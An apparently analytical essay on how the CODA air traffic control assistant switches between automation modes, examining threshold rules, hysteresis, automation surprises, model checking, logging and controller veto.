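Suppose a controller is drowsy at four in the morning, with three aircraft crossing the sector on separate routes and one routine handover coming up. Traffic and task load are rated Low now and in the forecast, so each scores 1.0. Readiness is rated High now and in the forecast because drowsiness counts as a need for support, so it scores 3.0.

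The largest score is therefore 3.0, the highest possible. If the system is confident in its reading and the condition lasts, CODA can rise to Proactive-Strong under the formula, although according to the accompanying text, traffic or task load should also be high. The assistant then does the handover for the controller, removing the one task likely to make them look closely at an aircraft.

During a rush, taking tasks away from the controller should reduce strain, so the index falls and the assistant can take less initiative. If the controller is drowsy, however, doing so may deepen the drowsiness, which keeps the index high and the assistant in its most proactive mode.

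Proactive-Strong makes this worse because it treats silence as consent, so a controller who is nodding off will permit every transfer. In Proactive-Light, unanswered offers would change nothing, and a series of them would be a sign that something was wrong.

A single readiness index combines workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness, so a controller with too much to do and one with too little can both be rated High. CODA measures several of these states separately before combining them, so a policy could respond differently to overload and disengagement.

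The example responses in CORDIS all suit an overloaded controller. Splitting a quiet sector, for instance, would leave a drowsy controller with even less to do.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a cockpit assistant by Wen and colleagues, takes a different approach to underload. It estimates a pilot's mental state from blood flow in the brain, reduces its guidance to essential commands when the pilot is overloaded, and adds details such as updates on the environment when the pilot is underloaded. Causse and colleagues report that eight licensed pilots tested it in a virtual cockpit and spent more of their time in the best range for working memory and perception. But the pilots had preflight procedures to carry out, and more information may help less when a controller has been watching three aircraft for an hour.

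The right response also depends on why the controller is drowsy. A bored controller may recover if the assistant leaves them the routine work, but one who has slept badly may make mistakes with it and needs a colleague to take over. In CODA's last workshop, controllers suggested that the system should alert a supervisor when a controller is overloaded or fatigued. The supervisor can then arrange relief, which the system cannot do by changing mode.

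A drowsy controller may forget the handover altogether, so there is still a case for some automation. The assistant could leave the task to the controller, but send a reminder shortly before the handover is due and alert the supervisor if it does not happen.

The March 2025 trial did not include a long quiet shift. The closest scenario was one in which traffic declined, but it was designed to study recovery after high demand. Vigilance was also among the states that CODA predicted least well, so the system may give little warning during long quiet shifts, when more automation could do the most harm.

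## Making changes of mode predictable

CODA's rules for changing mode are deterministic, because the software compares a score with fixed thresholds and the same inputs always give the same result. But to foresee a change, a controller must know the rule, the inputs and how long the inputs have stayed at their current level. The score depends on six ratings with 729 possible combinations, and two of the ratings describe the controller's own mental state.

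### How fixed rules surprise pilots

Airline pilots ran into this problem when cockpits gained automation with many modes. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Pilots who reported such incidents asked questions like "How did I get into this mode?" Sometimes the system had changed mode without a direct command, based on its own logic and sensor input. For example, an autopilot may do this when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when a pilot's setting would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

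Designers often responded to these incidents by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That could be true even though the system surprised its users. The designers knew the logic thoroughly, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and the rest in service.

An Airbus A320 crashed on approach near Strasbourg in 1992. The usual explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees and dialled in 33, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated this as 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, 3.3 degrees is only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the crew intended. SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in situation awareness, lists the crash as a "possible" mode awareness error. That caution is reasonable because investigators had to infer what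 the pilots meant to do. If the explanation is correct, the autopilot followed a fixed rule, but the crew could not foresee the result without knowing the mode.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding what it does, and predicting what will happen next. The Strasbourg accident looks like a failure to identify the mode, and CODA's permanent mode display offers some protection against that. The display helps less with prediction, because a controller who correctly reads "Proactive-Light" at 10:02 may still not expect a change to "Proactive-Strong" at 10:03.

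According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Proactive-Strong acts without instruction by design, so CODA has to rely on training and feedback to limit surprises.

Operators need more than a label on a screen to notice a change of mode. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through a target altitude, and seldom from the displays. An air traffic controller has even fewer cues, because the radar picture looks the same whether the controller or the automation makes a coordination call. The controller may discover the change only when a colleague in the next sector asks why the same call is coming twice.

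Woods and Sarter observe that the burdens of dealing with automation tend to fall when the operator is least able to handle them, as they would when a rush moves CODA into a more proactive mode.

### CODA's four transition rules

CODA takes the largest of its three index scores, S, and applies these rules:

| Change of mode | Condition | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | S is at or above the entry threshold for Proactive-Light, θ↑L | At least τ↑ |
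| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | S is at or above the entry threshold for Proactive-Strong, θ↑S, and CODA has a readiness estimate with enough confidence | At least τ↑ |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | S is at or below the exit threshold for Proactive-Strong, θ↓S | At least τ↓ |
| | Or the readiness estimate is missing or has too little confidence | No stated time |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | S is at or below the exit threshold for Proactive-Light, θ↓L | At least τ↓ |
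| | Or the readiness estimate is missing or has too little confidence | No stated time |

The last condition conflicts with CODA's permission to use Proactive-Light without a readiness estimate.

The rules limit rapid switching in two ways. The threshold for entering a mode is higher than the threshold for leaving it (hysteresis), so a small fall in the score does not immediately undo a change. A condition must also last for a set dwell time, τ↑ or τ↓, before the mode changes.

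Veyrié and colleagues give these values only as symbols. They say the thresholds for Proactive-Strong are typically higher than those for Proactive-Light, and τ↓ is at least as long as τ↑. They want the final values to be open to audit and to suit each sector's practices and training. An earlier CODA paper by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, called for infrequent mode changes so that controllers could recognise and adapt to each mode, but said the maximum frequency "needs scientific backing".

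### A score that hovers at the threshold

Suppose traffic is Low now and forecast to be High. With the earlier example weights of 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the forecast, its score is 1.8. Task load is Medium now, but its forecast alternates between Low and Medium because one expected task keeps appearing and disappearing, so the task load score alternates between 1.6 and 2.0. If the readiness score is lower than 1.8, S alternates between 1.8 and 2.0.

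The table shows what happens if S starts at 1.8 with the assistant in Manual. With a single threshold, the assistant is in Proactive-Light when S is 2.0 or above and in Manual when S is lower. All these settings are illustrative.

| Rule | S alternates every 20 seconds | S alternates every 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 2.0, no dwell time | Mode changes every 20 seconds | Mode changes every 40 seconds |
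| Single threshold of 2.0, 30-second dwell time | No change | Mode changes every 40 seconds, each time 30 seconds late |
| Enter at 2.0 and leave at 1.6, no dwell time | One change to Proactive-Light | One change to Proactive-Light |
| Enter at 2.0 and leave at 1.6, 30-second dwell time | No change | One change to Proactive-Light, 30 seconds late |

Without safeguards, the controller would see three mode changes a minute in the first case, all caused by one uncertain task. A 30-second dwell time prevents them because neither score lasts long enough to trigger a change.

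The same dwell time works poorly when the score alternates every 40 seconds. The system enters Proactive-Light 30 seconds after the score rises and leaves 30 seconds after it falls, so the score is high for only the first 10 seconds of each 40-second stay. Hysteresis stops this switching, but it would not if the score swung between 1.4 and 2.2. A policy therefore needs both a dwell time to filter out brief changes and hysteresis to filter out small ones.

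The gap between the thresholds must also contain a value that S can take. With these weights, S can never be 1.9, so an exit threshold of 1.9 would work no better in this example than a single threshold of 2.0.

Both safeguards make the mode depend on the past. At a steady score of 1.8, one controller's assistant could be in Manual and another's in Proactive-Light because the second sector had been busier ten minutes earlier. The rule is still deterministic, but a controller taking over the position cannot work out the mode from the current traffic alone.

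### The cost of stability

A longer dwell time filters out longer fluctuations, but it also delays every real change. Suppose a thunderstorm makes several pilots ask for detours at once, and S jumps from 1.0 to 3.0. With τ↑ at 30 seconds, the assistant enters Proactive-Light after 30 seconds. It can enter Proactive-Strong at the same moment if the time already spent above the higher threshold counts. If the count restarts in the new mode, it enters Proactive-Strong after 60 seconds, so the controller could spend the first minute of a three-minute peak without automatic transfers.

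The delay also applies after the peak. The assistant stays in Proactive-Strong for at least τ↓, so the controller's silence still counts as consent even though they may no longer need the help.

CODA's forecasts are supposed to make up for the delay by starting the count before demand rises. This works only if a sector that is still quiet can reach the entry threshold when a rush is coming. With a threshold of 1.8 and a five-minute forecast horizon, the assistant could enter Proactive-Light four and a half minutes before the rush.

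Proactive-Strong is harder to reach early. If its entry threshold is 2.4, the assistant has to wait until current demand reaches Medium, unless the designers raise the forecast's weight to at least 0.7. But at 0.7, a sector whose demand is High now but forecast to be Low scores only 1.6, so the assistant might withdraw while the controller is still busy.

Forecasts help least with the storm because nobody predicted the detours, so the controller faces the full delay during the kind of peak that is hardest to prepare for.

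### Why not two modes, or six

The number of modes affects how predictable the changes are. With two modes, the controller would have only one boundary to learn, but crossing it would take the assistant straight from monitoring to starting transfers itself. CODA's intermediate mode makes each change smaller. The rules also move the assistant one step at a time, so when it is in Manual, the controller knows that the next mode must be Proactive-Light, even if it lasts only a moment.

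More modes would mean more rules. A ladder of three modes has four possible changes, and a ladder of six has ten. If the system could jump between any two of six modes, there would be thirty. With six modes, the thresholds would also be close together, because nine possible scores leave little room for hysteresis around each of the five boundaries.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, share the CODA designers' concern that extra modes give operators more to learn and monitor. The controllers at CODA's second workshop thought three levels were enough for a workable understanding. Their opinion supports keeping the number of modes small, but it doesn't show that controllers can predict changes between three modes.

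### Seeing a change five minutes ahead

The two controllers at the last workshop wanted the display to show five to six minutes of the past and the future, with the modes in colour on the time bar. They said that what happens five minutes ahead affects their strategy, and that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". Two people cannot set a standard, but the request makes sense, because a controller planning the order of aircraft due in five minutes would want to know who will be handling the routine tasks by then.

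A five-minute preview needs a longer forecast than the score does. If the score uses a five-minute forecast, the score at 10:05 will depend on conditions expected at 10:10, so CODA must forecast ten minutes ahead to show at 10:00 which mode will apply at 10:05. It must also predict the controller's mental state, including stress and vigilance, both of which it forecast poorly in the March 2025 trial.

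The assistant cannot preview some mode changes. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the assistant loses the readiness estimate and therefore leaves Proactive-Strong, even in steady traffic.

A wrong preview can be worse than none. Suppose a controller leaves a coordination call for the assistant because the display shows that the mode will change to Proactive-Strong in five minutes. This saves the controller 20 seconds if the change happens, but if it doesn't, the call is late and takes an extra 60 seconds to sort out. With these invented figures, relying on previews saves time overall only if more than 75% of them are right. The controller also needs to know how often the mode changes without a preview, because every preview could be right even if half of the changes had none.

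Marsman and colleagues recommend showing the controller when a mode change is imminent and which mode is likely to come next in the current situation. The likely next mode could be shown with its condition, such as "Proactive-Strong if traffic keeps rising". This message stays accurate even if traffic does not rise, and the controller also learns from it what causes the change. But it doesn't show when the change will come, which the controller needs to know to plan.

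Another of their guidelines would have CODA vary the type of alert, for instance between sounds and visual signals, with the controller's mental load. This may help an overloaded controller who has stopped looking at part of the screen, but it could also make mode changes harder to notice. If the same change causes a sound one day and only a banner the next, a controller who has learned to listen for the sound could miss it.

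Designers could also turn the preview into a commitment by barring the system from moving to Proactive-Strong until the display has announced the change for a set time. A forecasting error could still cancel an announced change, but it could not cause a move to Proactive-Strong without warning. With a five-minute commitment, the system would make no automatic transfers for five minutes after the unexpected storm. A 30-second commitment need not add any delay, because the display could count down the existing dwell time, but it would give the controllers far less notice than they wanted.

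### A policy optimised for performance

CODA's designers chose simple rules that they could explain. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) instead let software learn by trial and error when to switch modes. They simulate a project that either a human directs with AI assistance or an AI runs alone. Each error makes others more likely for a while. When the human is in charge, checking weakens this effect but takes effort.

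The learned policy is trained to maximise a single score, which increases with progress and quality and decreases with operating costs, checking, risk and each handover. Yan and colleagues compare it with never switching and with an approximate benchmark that has full information about the simulation. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Who starts in charge | Never switch | Learned policy | Full-information benchmark |
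|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −98.13 | −93.61 | −93.26 |
| Human | −96.03 | −94.68 | −94.23 |

The learned policy gains 4.52 points over leaving the AI in charge and 1.35 over leaving the human in charge. Without a record of when errors occurred, the same learning method scores −97.22 when the human starts in charge, which is worse than never switching. All these results come from a simulation in which the researchers set how errors spread and how well checking works.

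Even someone who knew the policy perfectly could not predict exactly when it would switch. The policy sets a rate of switching, ν, and chance determines the moment. At a constant rate, the probability of a switch within time *h* is

1 − e^(−ν*h*)

and the average wait is 1/ν. At the highest permitted rate of 4, the average wait is 0.25 time units in a run of 8. There is still a 37% chance that the switch has not happened after 0.25 units, and a 5% chance after 0.75. Yan and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee an immediate emergency stop and that critical incidents may need a separate override.

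The random timing is probably not what makes the policy perform well. In the benchmark, the best switching rate is

ν = (advantage of switching − 0.20) / 0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The advantage is how much more the rest of the run is worth with the other party in charge, and 0.20 is the handover fee. The division by 0.30 comes from a penalty on high switching rates. Without that penalty and the upper limit, the best policy would switch as soon as the advantage exceeded the fee.

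The formula also produces hysteresis, because the benchmark leaves control where it is if either party's advantage is less than 0.20. Once a designer accounts for the burden each change places on the operator, the best-performing policy also avoids switching for small gains, so hysteresis does not necessarily sacrifice performance for predictability.

Removing the random timing would make the learned policy deterministic, but a person would still struggle to predict its decisions because it passes 40 measures of past errors, which fade at different speeds, through neural networks. The operator would face the same problem as the pilots, with a rule that is even harder to learn.

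The fee accounts for the handover but not for surprise, and a large enough extra penalty for surprise would cancel the gain from switching. When the human starts in charge, the learned policy switches about twice per run and gains 1.35 over never switching. An extra penalty of 0.67 per switch, a little over three times the fee, would cancel that gain. When the AI starts in charge, the extra penalty would have to be about 3.1, because the gain is larger and there are fewer switches. Predictability therefore matters more when the fixed arrangement is already fairly good. In CODA, the fixed arrangement is an experienced controller doing routine tasks by hand, which may work well enough that switching would add little.

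Yan and colleagues also tested doubling the handover penalty. When the human started in control, the average number of switches fell from 2.0 to 0.7 and the score fell to −96.17, no better than never switching. But the policy could have avoided the penalty by never switching, so some of the fall must come from imperfect training. Their error ranges do not include variation between training runs, so small differences between policies are hard to interpret.

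They did not test a simple rule with hysteresis, such as taking over after two errors close together and handing back after a long quiet spell. Such a rule might achieve most of the learned policy's gain, in which case mode changes could be made predictable with little loss of performance. A similar comparison for CODA would run its published rules and an optimised policy on the same traffic. The researchers could pause the simulation at intervals and ask controllers which mode they expected a minute later. Many of these pauses would need to come just before a change, because otherwise a controller who always answered "the same as now" would score well without understanding the rules.

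## Checking the written rules for gaps and contradictions

A controller cannot easily work out CODA's mode from six ratings, but a computer can quickly check every combination of them. Writing a policy as formulas therefore lets designers find contradictions before controllers meet them under time pressure. Veyrié and colleagues publish their rules in enough detail for anyone to try this. The counts, mismatches and repairs below are not in their paper but come from applying its rules to example values.

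### Counting the states

CODA's six ratings, each Low, Medium or High, have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or states. Suppose the weights are again 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the forecast, the assistant enters Proactive-Light at 2.0 and Proactive-Strong at 2.6, and the readiness data is reliable. Of the nine possible pairs of ratings for each index, four score below 2.0, three score from 2.0 to 2.4, and two score 2.6 or more.

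The largest of the three scores decides the mode, so the assistant stays in Manual only if all three are below 2.0, which happens in 4³ = 64 states. All three are below 2.6 in 7³ = 343 states, so 343 − 64 = 279 states reach Proactive-Light but not Proactive-Strong. The other 386 states qualify for Proactive-Strong if they last long enough.

More than half of the states therefore qualify for the most proactive mode, but this doesn't mean that the assistant would spend more than half its time there. A quiet sector may stay in a single state for most of the night. The counts are more useful for comparing the formula with the designers' own descriptions of when Proactive-Strong should apply. If "high" means a score of at least 2.6, the descriptions are much narrower:

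| Where the condition appears | What Proactive-Strong requires, besides reliable readiness data | States |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Any one of the three scores is high | 386 |
| Description of the readiness index | Readiness is high, and so is traffic or task load | 64 |
| Description of the traffic index | Traffic and task load are both high | 36 |
| Worked example | All three are high | 8 |

The descriptions are informal, and the designers may not have meant them as complete conditions. But a programmer working from the text would build a very different assistant than a programmer working from the formula. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, call it a system ambiguity when systems built from the same specification behave differently. In the specification they checked, 23 changes of state had more than one possible outcome,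 and all 23 came from three ambiguities.

### Readiness without demand

In 32 states, traffic and task load both score below 2.0, but a readiness score of at least 2.6 is enough to move the assistant to Proactive-Strong. The formula allows this because it omits the text's rule, which also requires demand. The drowsy controller with three aircraft was in one of these states.

Changing the weights or thresholds would not solve this. An index that is High both now and in the forecast scores 3.0, the maximum, whatever the weights are. Any threshold that allows Proactive-Strong at all therefore allows readiness alone to trigger it.

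In most periods when a sector is quiet, the mode matters little, because few tasks are waiting and readiness can never make an excluded task eligible. The mode does matter when the controller is drowsy.

### Demand without need

Conversely, in another 32 states, readiness is Low now and in the forecast, meaning that the controller is coping well, but traffic or task load scores at least 2.6 and the assistant still qualifies for Proactive-Strong. The formula requires CODA's estimate of the controller's state to be reliable, but doesn't restrict what that estimate is. The assistant can therefore act without first asking a controller who is reliably reported as fine, yet must still ask a controller in the same traffic whose sensor is loose.

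The designers may have wanted the estimate to show that the controller is fit to supervise, since Proactive-Strong depends on the controller objecting in time and an alert controller is more likely to do so. That aim is reasonable, but it would make a high readiness index a reason to avoid Proactive-Strong, whereas CODA treats a high index as a reason to enter it. The same number cannot be evidence both that the controller needs help and that the controller can safely oversee the automation.

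If the designers want to follow their own text, they can keep the threshold of 2.6 for the largest score and add two conditions:

- Readiness must score at least 2.0.
- Traffic or task load must score at least 2.0.

This removes 160 of the 386 states. In 32 of them, readiness triggered action without demand, and in 128, demand triggered action although readiness scored below 2.0. The other 226 states still qualify.

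The rule for leaving Proactive-Strong needs a matching change. Otherwise, the assistant would stay there while traffic was heavy, even after the controller had recovered. It should leave when either of the added conditions has gone unmet for the dwell time. The exit threshold should be slightly lower than the entry threshold to prevent rapid switching.

One drawback of the repair is that a controller who copes well in heavy traffic must keep answering offers. The repair also doesn't distinguish drowsiness from overload, so a drowsy controller in moderate traffic could still qualify. An organisation that cares more about fitness to supervise would need a different rule, with an upper limit on readiness.

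### When the readiness data disappears

CODA is allowed to use Proactive-Light without a reliable readiness estimate, but one of its transition rules returns the assistant to Manual if the estimate "becomes unavailable/low-confidence".

Suppose a programmer treats this as a standing condition, which applies for as long as the data is missing. Traffic is heavy, the dwell time is 30 seconds and a sensor has come loose. After 30 seconds, the assistant enters Proactive-Light, but it returns to Manual at once because the data is still missing. Traffic is still heavy, so the count starts again, and the controller sees offers appear and vanish every 30 seconds until the sensor recovers or traffic falls.

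When readiness is left out of the calculation, 65 of the 81 combinations of traffic and task load score high enough to start this loop. Hysteresis cannot stop the loop because the score isn't changing, and the dwell time only slows it down.

The word "becomes" supports a more charitable reading, in which the rule applies only once, when the data disappears. This removes the loop, but the assistant still withdraws its offers for at least 30 seconds during a rush. The same loose sensor would also move an assistant from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, or from Proactive-Light to Manual, so the controller who had been getting less help would lose all of it.

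Veyrié and colleagues allow an organisation to keep the assistant in Manual when the estimate is missing, and the rule may have been written with that choice in mind. If so, the rule for entering Proactive-Light should also require a reliable estimate, but it doesn't.

The loop ends once each organisation sets a ceiling for periods without reliable data and the designers change the rules to match. If the ceiling is Proactive-Light, they delete the condition that returns the assistant to Manual. If the ceiling is Manual, they keep that condition and add the missing requirement to the entry rule.

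CODA has separate entry and exit thresholds for its score but only one minimum for confidence. If the minimum is 70% and intermittent data moves confidence between 68% and 72%, the assistant could leave Proactive-Strong at every dip and return after every dwell time. Requiring 80% to enter and 70% to stay would prevent this repeated switching without delaying the exit.

### Model checking

Counting is enough to find the states in which one index acts alone, but it cannot find the loop, because each state is fine by itself and the problem is the order in which they follow one another. Engineers find problems like this with model checking, in which a program explores every sequence of events that a simplified description of a system allows.

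In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA simulator study. The captain of an MD-88 airliner had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off, which disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with no limit. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, only after the captain stepped in.

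Rushby's analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the automation as a state machine, a list of possible states and of the events that change them. Here the state consists of the climb mode and whether the altitude limit is armed.
2. Describe what a pilot might reasonably believe as another state machine. Rushby's pilot believes that an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it.
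3. State how the two should agree. Whenever the pilot believes the aircraft will level off, the autopilot must be set to do so, and the reverse.
4. Have the program try the events in every possible order.
5. If the two ever disagree, read the sequence of events that led there.

The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of events that matches the actual incident: the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

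Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the incident by hand and proposed a change to the autopilot. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new surprise, in which choosing to hold the current altitude disarmed the limit. He reversed part of the change, and the program found another. A pilot who pressed the arming button again while the aircraft was levelling off would believe the limit was cancelled, although the aircraft was still levelling off. The search finished without an error only after one more change. A careful manual repair had introduced a fault even though this system had just seven reachable states, so the repairs to CODA's rules may also have introduced faults.

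A model of CODA would be larger but still small. Its 729 combinations of ratings, three modes, and reliable or unreliable data make 4,374 states. Adding one timer for moving up and another for moving down, each with four values, gives about 70,000 states. More than twenty years ago, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine.

The second state machine is also useful for CODA. A controller might believe that the assistant enters Proactive-Strong when traffic or task load is high, forgetting about readiness. With the example values, this belief is wrong in the 98 states where readiness is the only score of 2.6 or more. Designers could change the rule, teach it better or show the cause on the display.

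Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review many studies of this kind in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Degani, Heymann and colleagues compared a model of the automation with a model of its user for an autopilot, a car's cruise control and an automatic landing system. Heymann and Degani later reversed the method to work out how little an operator needs to know. They start with a full model of the automation and sort its states into groups that the operator must be able to tell apart. They then merge states within each group if this cannot mislead the operator about what happens next. The reduced model is a specification for the display.

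CODA's published entry rules sort the 729 combinations into three groups by largest score: below 2.0, from 2.0 to 2.4, and 2.6 or more. A controller can foresee a move up by seeing the group, the current mode, whether the readiness data is reliable and how much of the dwell time has passed. That is far less to follow than six ratings, although foreseeing a move down would also require the exit thresholds.

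### Three properties of the policy

Engineers can also test a rule directly by expressing a property it should have as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. In the formulas below, AG means "in every state the system can reach" and AX means "in every possible next state". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". *M* is the readiness score, and *D* is the larger of the traffic and task-load scores.

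**The assistant enters Proactive-Strong only if there is both demand and a need for support.**

AG((mode = Light ∧ (*D* < 2.0 ∨ *M* < 2.0)) → AX(mode ≠ Strong))

**Without a reliable readiness estimate, the assistant is never in Proactive-Strong one step later.**

AG(¬reliable → AX(mode ≠ Strong))

In organisations that allow Proactive-Light without a readiness estimate, missing readiness data does not switch the assistant from Proactive-Light to Manual while demand is high. The controller can still select Manual.

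AG((mode = Light ∧ ¬reliable ∧ *D* ≥ 2.0 ∧ ¬manual selected) → AX(mode ≠ Manual))

A hand check shows that the published rules satisfy only one of the three properties, the one about unreliable estimates. The case of the drowsy controller violates the requirement for both demand and need. The requirement to stay in Proactive-Light fails on either reading of "becomes", repeatedly if the condition is a standing one and once if it is not. The repaired rules satisfy all three properties, but given what happened to the autopilot, a designer should confirm this with a model checker before relying on it.

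Similar formulas can test the display. Bolton and colleagues describe a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. While the pump is running, the top line of its screen shows one of three messages. Researchers checked whether the pump was delivering medicine exactly when one of those messages was showing. The check failed because pressing a function key replaced the message while the medicine was still flowing. For CODA, the equivalent check would be whether the screen shows "Proactive-Strong" in exactly those states where silence counts as consent.

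### What the proofs cannot cover

These proofs are about the values the software receives, which may be wrong. If a sensor wrongly reports, with 90% confidence, that a controller is strained, the assistant enters Proactive-Strong and every property still holds, because "reliable" in the formulas means only that the software's confidence is above the minimum. A traffic rating that misses an unusual detour causes the same problem. Checking the rules can't catch these errors, so engineers have to test sensors and forecasts against what actually happened.

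The model of the person may also be wrong. Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run through in their heads. A controller may believe one thing about Proactive-Strong at the start of a shift and another after a confusing hour. Rushby partly allowed for this by adding an event that randomly reversed the pilot's belief. With that event included, a light showing whether the altitude limit was armed prevented surprises, as long as the pilot looked at it before every action.

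A busy operator may struggle to meet that proviso. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. He presents it as a way to find faults, which makes a rough model of the operator more acceptable. A design that confuses even a simple, attentive and consistent operator needs changing, but a design that passes may still confuse real operators.

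The description of the machine can also differ from the real machine. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched those of the real MD-88 autopilot. Bolton and colleagues warn that an invalid model can produce problems the real system doesn't have and miss ones it does. A failed property is only a sign of possible trouble, which specialists then have to examine or test with users.

Simulation can fill some of these gaps by representing traffic and human behaviour in more detail, but it covers far fewer sequences than model checking. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in design. For CODA, a model checker could find a suspicious sequence of ratings, and controllers could then work through it in a simulator.

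### The decision tree

One of Veyrié and colleagues' two checks is a decision tree, a chain of questions about the six ratings that ends in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. They limit the tree's depth, for example to four levels. A tree with four yes-or-no questions on each path has at most 2⁴ = 16 endpoints, or leaves, so each covers about 46 states on average.

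The benefit of the short rules is that people can read them. A safety analyst can discuss 16 rules with controllers in a meeting, but would probably stop paying attention long before the end of a list of 729 states. If one rule recommends more automation for a controller in light traffic, somebody is likely to notice.

But a tree this small cannot reproduce the threshold rule exactly. With the example values, an index scores at least 2.6 only if it is High now and at least Medium in the forecast. Suppose the tree's four questions show that traffic and task load are both High now but Low in the forecast. The tree must then give the same recommendation whether readiness is Low both now and in the forecast or High in both, although the formula gives different modes for these two cases. Changing the order of the questions only moves the problem to other states.

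The tree's inputs also omit two things the runtime rules use, the current mode and how long a condition has lasted, so it can't represent hysteresis or dwell time. It may be a good summary of when more help seems appropriate, but approving it does not approve the rules that change the mode.

This also affects the explanations shown to the controller. Veyrié and colleagues suggest taking the displayed reason, such as high traffic, from the path through the tree, but they describe the threshold rules as the policy that runs during work. If those rules change the mode because of readiness, and the tree's path doesn't test readiness, the controller will see the wrong reason. The displayed reason should come from whichever rule made the change. Designers could still use the tree for review if they run both the tree and the threshold rules on all 729 states and list every disagreement.

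### The 215 judgements

The other check compares the policy with people's opinions. Project partners, engineering and controller students, and expert controllers filled in short online questionnaires. For each answer, they considered one combination of traffic, task load and mental state, and recommended more automation, less automation or no change. The team collected 215 answers.

Even if each of the 215 judgements were about a different state, they would cover only 29% of the 729 states. Checking whether two people agree about a state requires repeats, and every repeat lowers the coverage. If the questionnaires left out the forecasts, there would be only 27 states, with about eight judgements for each. That would be a fair number for measuring agreement, but it would provide no evidence on whether CODA should act early.

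Partners who helped design the assistant may share the assumptions that the exercise is meant to test, so their answers should be counted separately from the expert controllers'. Veyrié and colleagues treat the judgements only as preliminary material for adjusting thresholds, and rely on the workshops to assess whether the policy is acceptable.

A better use of the same effort would be to ask controllers about the states where the answer is in doubt. The repair to Proactive-Strong changes the result in 160 states, so 215 judgements would cover each state once and 55 of them twice. If controllers mostly wanted Proactive-Strong when traffic was heavy and they were coping well, the designers should correct the text and keep that part of the formula.

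### Logs

A written policy also lets people check afterwards whether the assistant followed it. Veyrié and colleagues want CODA to log which index crossed which threshold at each change of mode. This log would be enough for a short explanation, but not for finding the faults described above, because an entry such as "traffic reached 2.6" does not show that the controller was coping well at the time.

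An investigator needs enough information to rerun the decision. For each mode change, the log should record all six ratings, the confidence in the readiness estimate, the timers, the modes before and after, the rule that applied, and the version of the software and its settings. It should also record changes that the policy blocked, because a log of only completed changes would not show that unreliable data had kept the assistant out of Proactive-Strong for most of a busy shift.

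In Arora and colleagues' code-review example, the log links each comment to the rule that produced it and records whether the developer accepted or dismissed it. CODA records the tasks that controllers veto or take back. If these entries also included the state at the time, designers could see whether refusals cluster in particular states, which would be better evidence about those states than a questionnaire.

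### Tests to repeat after a change

A small adjustment to a setting can change the mode in many states. For example, lowering the threshold for Proactive-Strong from 2.6 to 2.4 adds 127 states to the 386 that qualify under the published formula. Designers should therefore list the mode for every state before and after a change and ask controllers to review the differences.

Such a list would also catch errors in the program. Most computers store 0.6 and 0.4 as slightly inexact binary fractions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, done one step at a time, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 comes to 2.5999999999999996, just below the threshold of 2.6. An index that is High now and Medium in the forecast would then fail to reach the threshold, and only 217 states, instead of 386, would qualify for Proactive-Strong. This error would not be visible in the formula. The programmer can avoid it by using whole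 numbers, with weights of 6 and 4 and a threshold of 26.

A new version of the model that estimates the controller's mental state needs a different test, because the rules have not changed and the list of 729 states will be identical. But if the new model rates many controllers High whom the old one rated Medium, the assistant will enter Proactive-Strong more often. Engineers can check for this by running recordings of past shifts through both versions and comparing the resulting modes. The recordings should include sensor failures and quiet nights as well as rushes.

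Arora and colleagues want developers to retest an AI agent after upgrading its model, checking referrals to a person and tiers of authority as well as accuracy. A more accurate model can still make more mistakes near a boundary. For the hospital system, they also require clinicians to approve the upgrade. They want every policy to set acceptance thresholds in advance and specify how to return to the previous version. For CODA, this would require restoring the old model together with its thresholds, because thresholds tuned for one model may be wrong for another.

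## Notice, veto and taking a task back

A controller who knows that the assistant has entered Proactive-Strong may still be unable to stop it from taking a particular task. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a person can intervene in an AI system only if they understand enough to recognise a need to act and have enough influence over the system to act effectively. The paper warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

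For an automatic transfer, both conditions must hold before a deadline. If a controller needs three seconds to notice the transfer, four to judge it and one to cancel it, a cancel button that disappears after five seconds doesn't leave enough time to stop the transfer.

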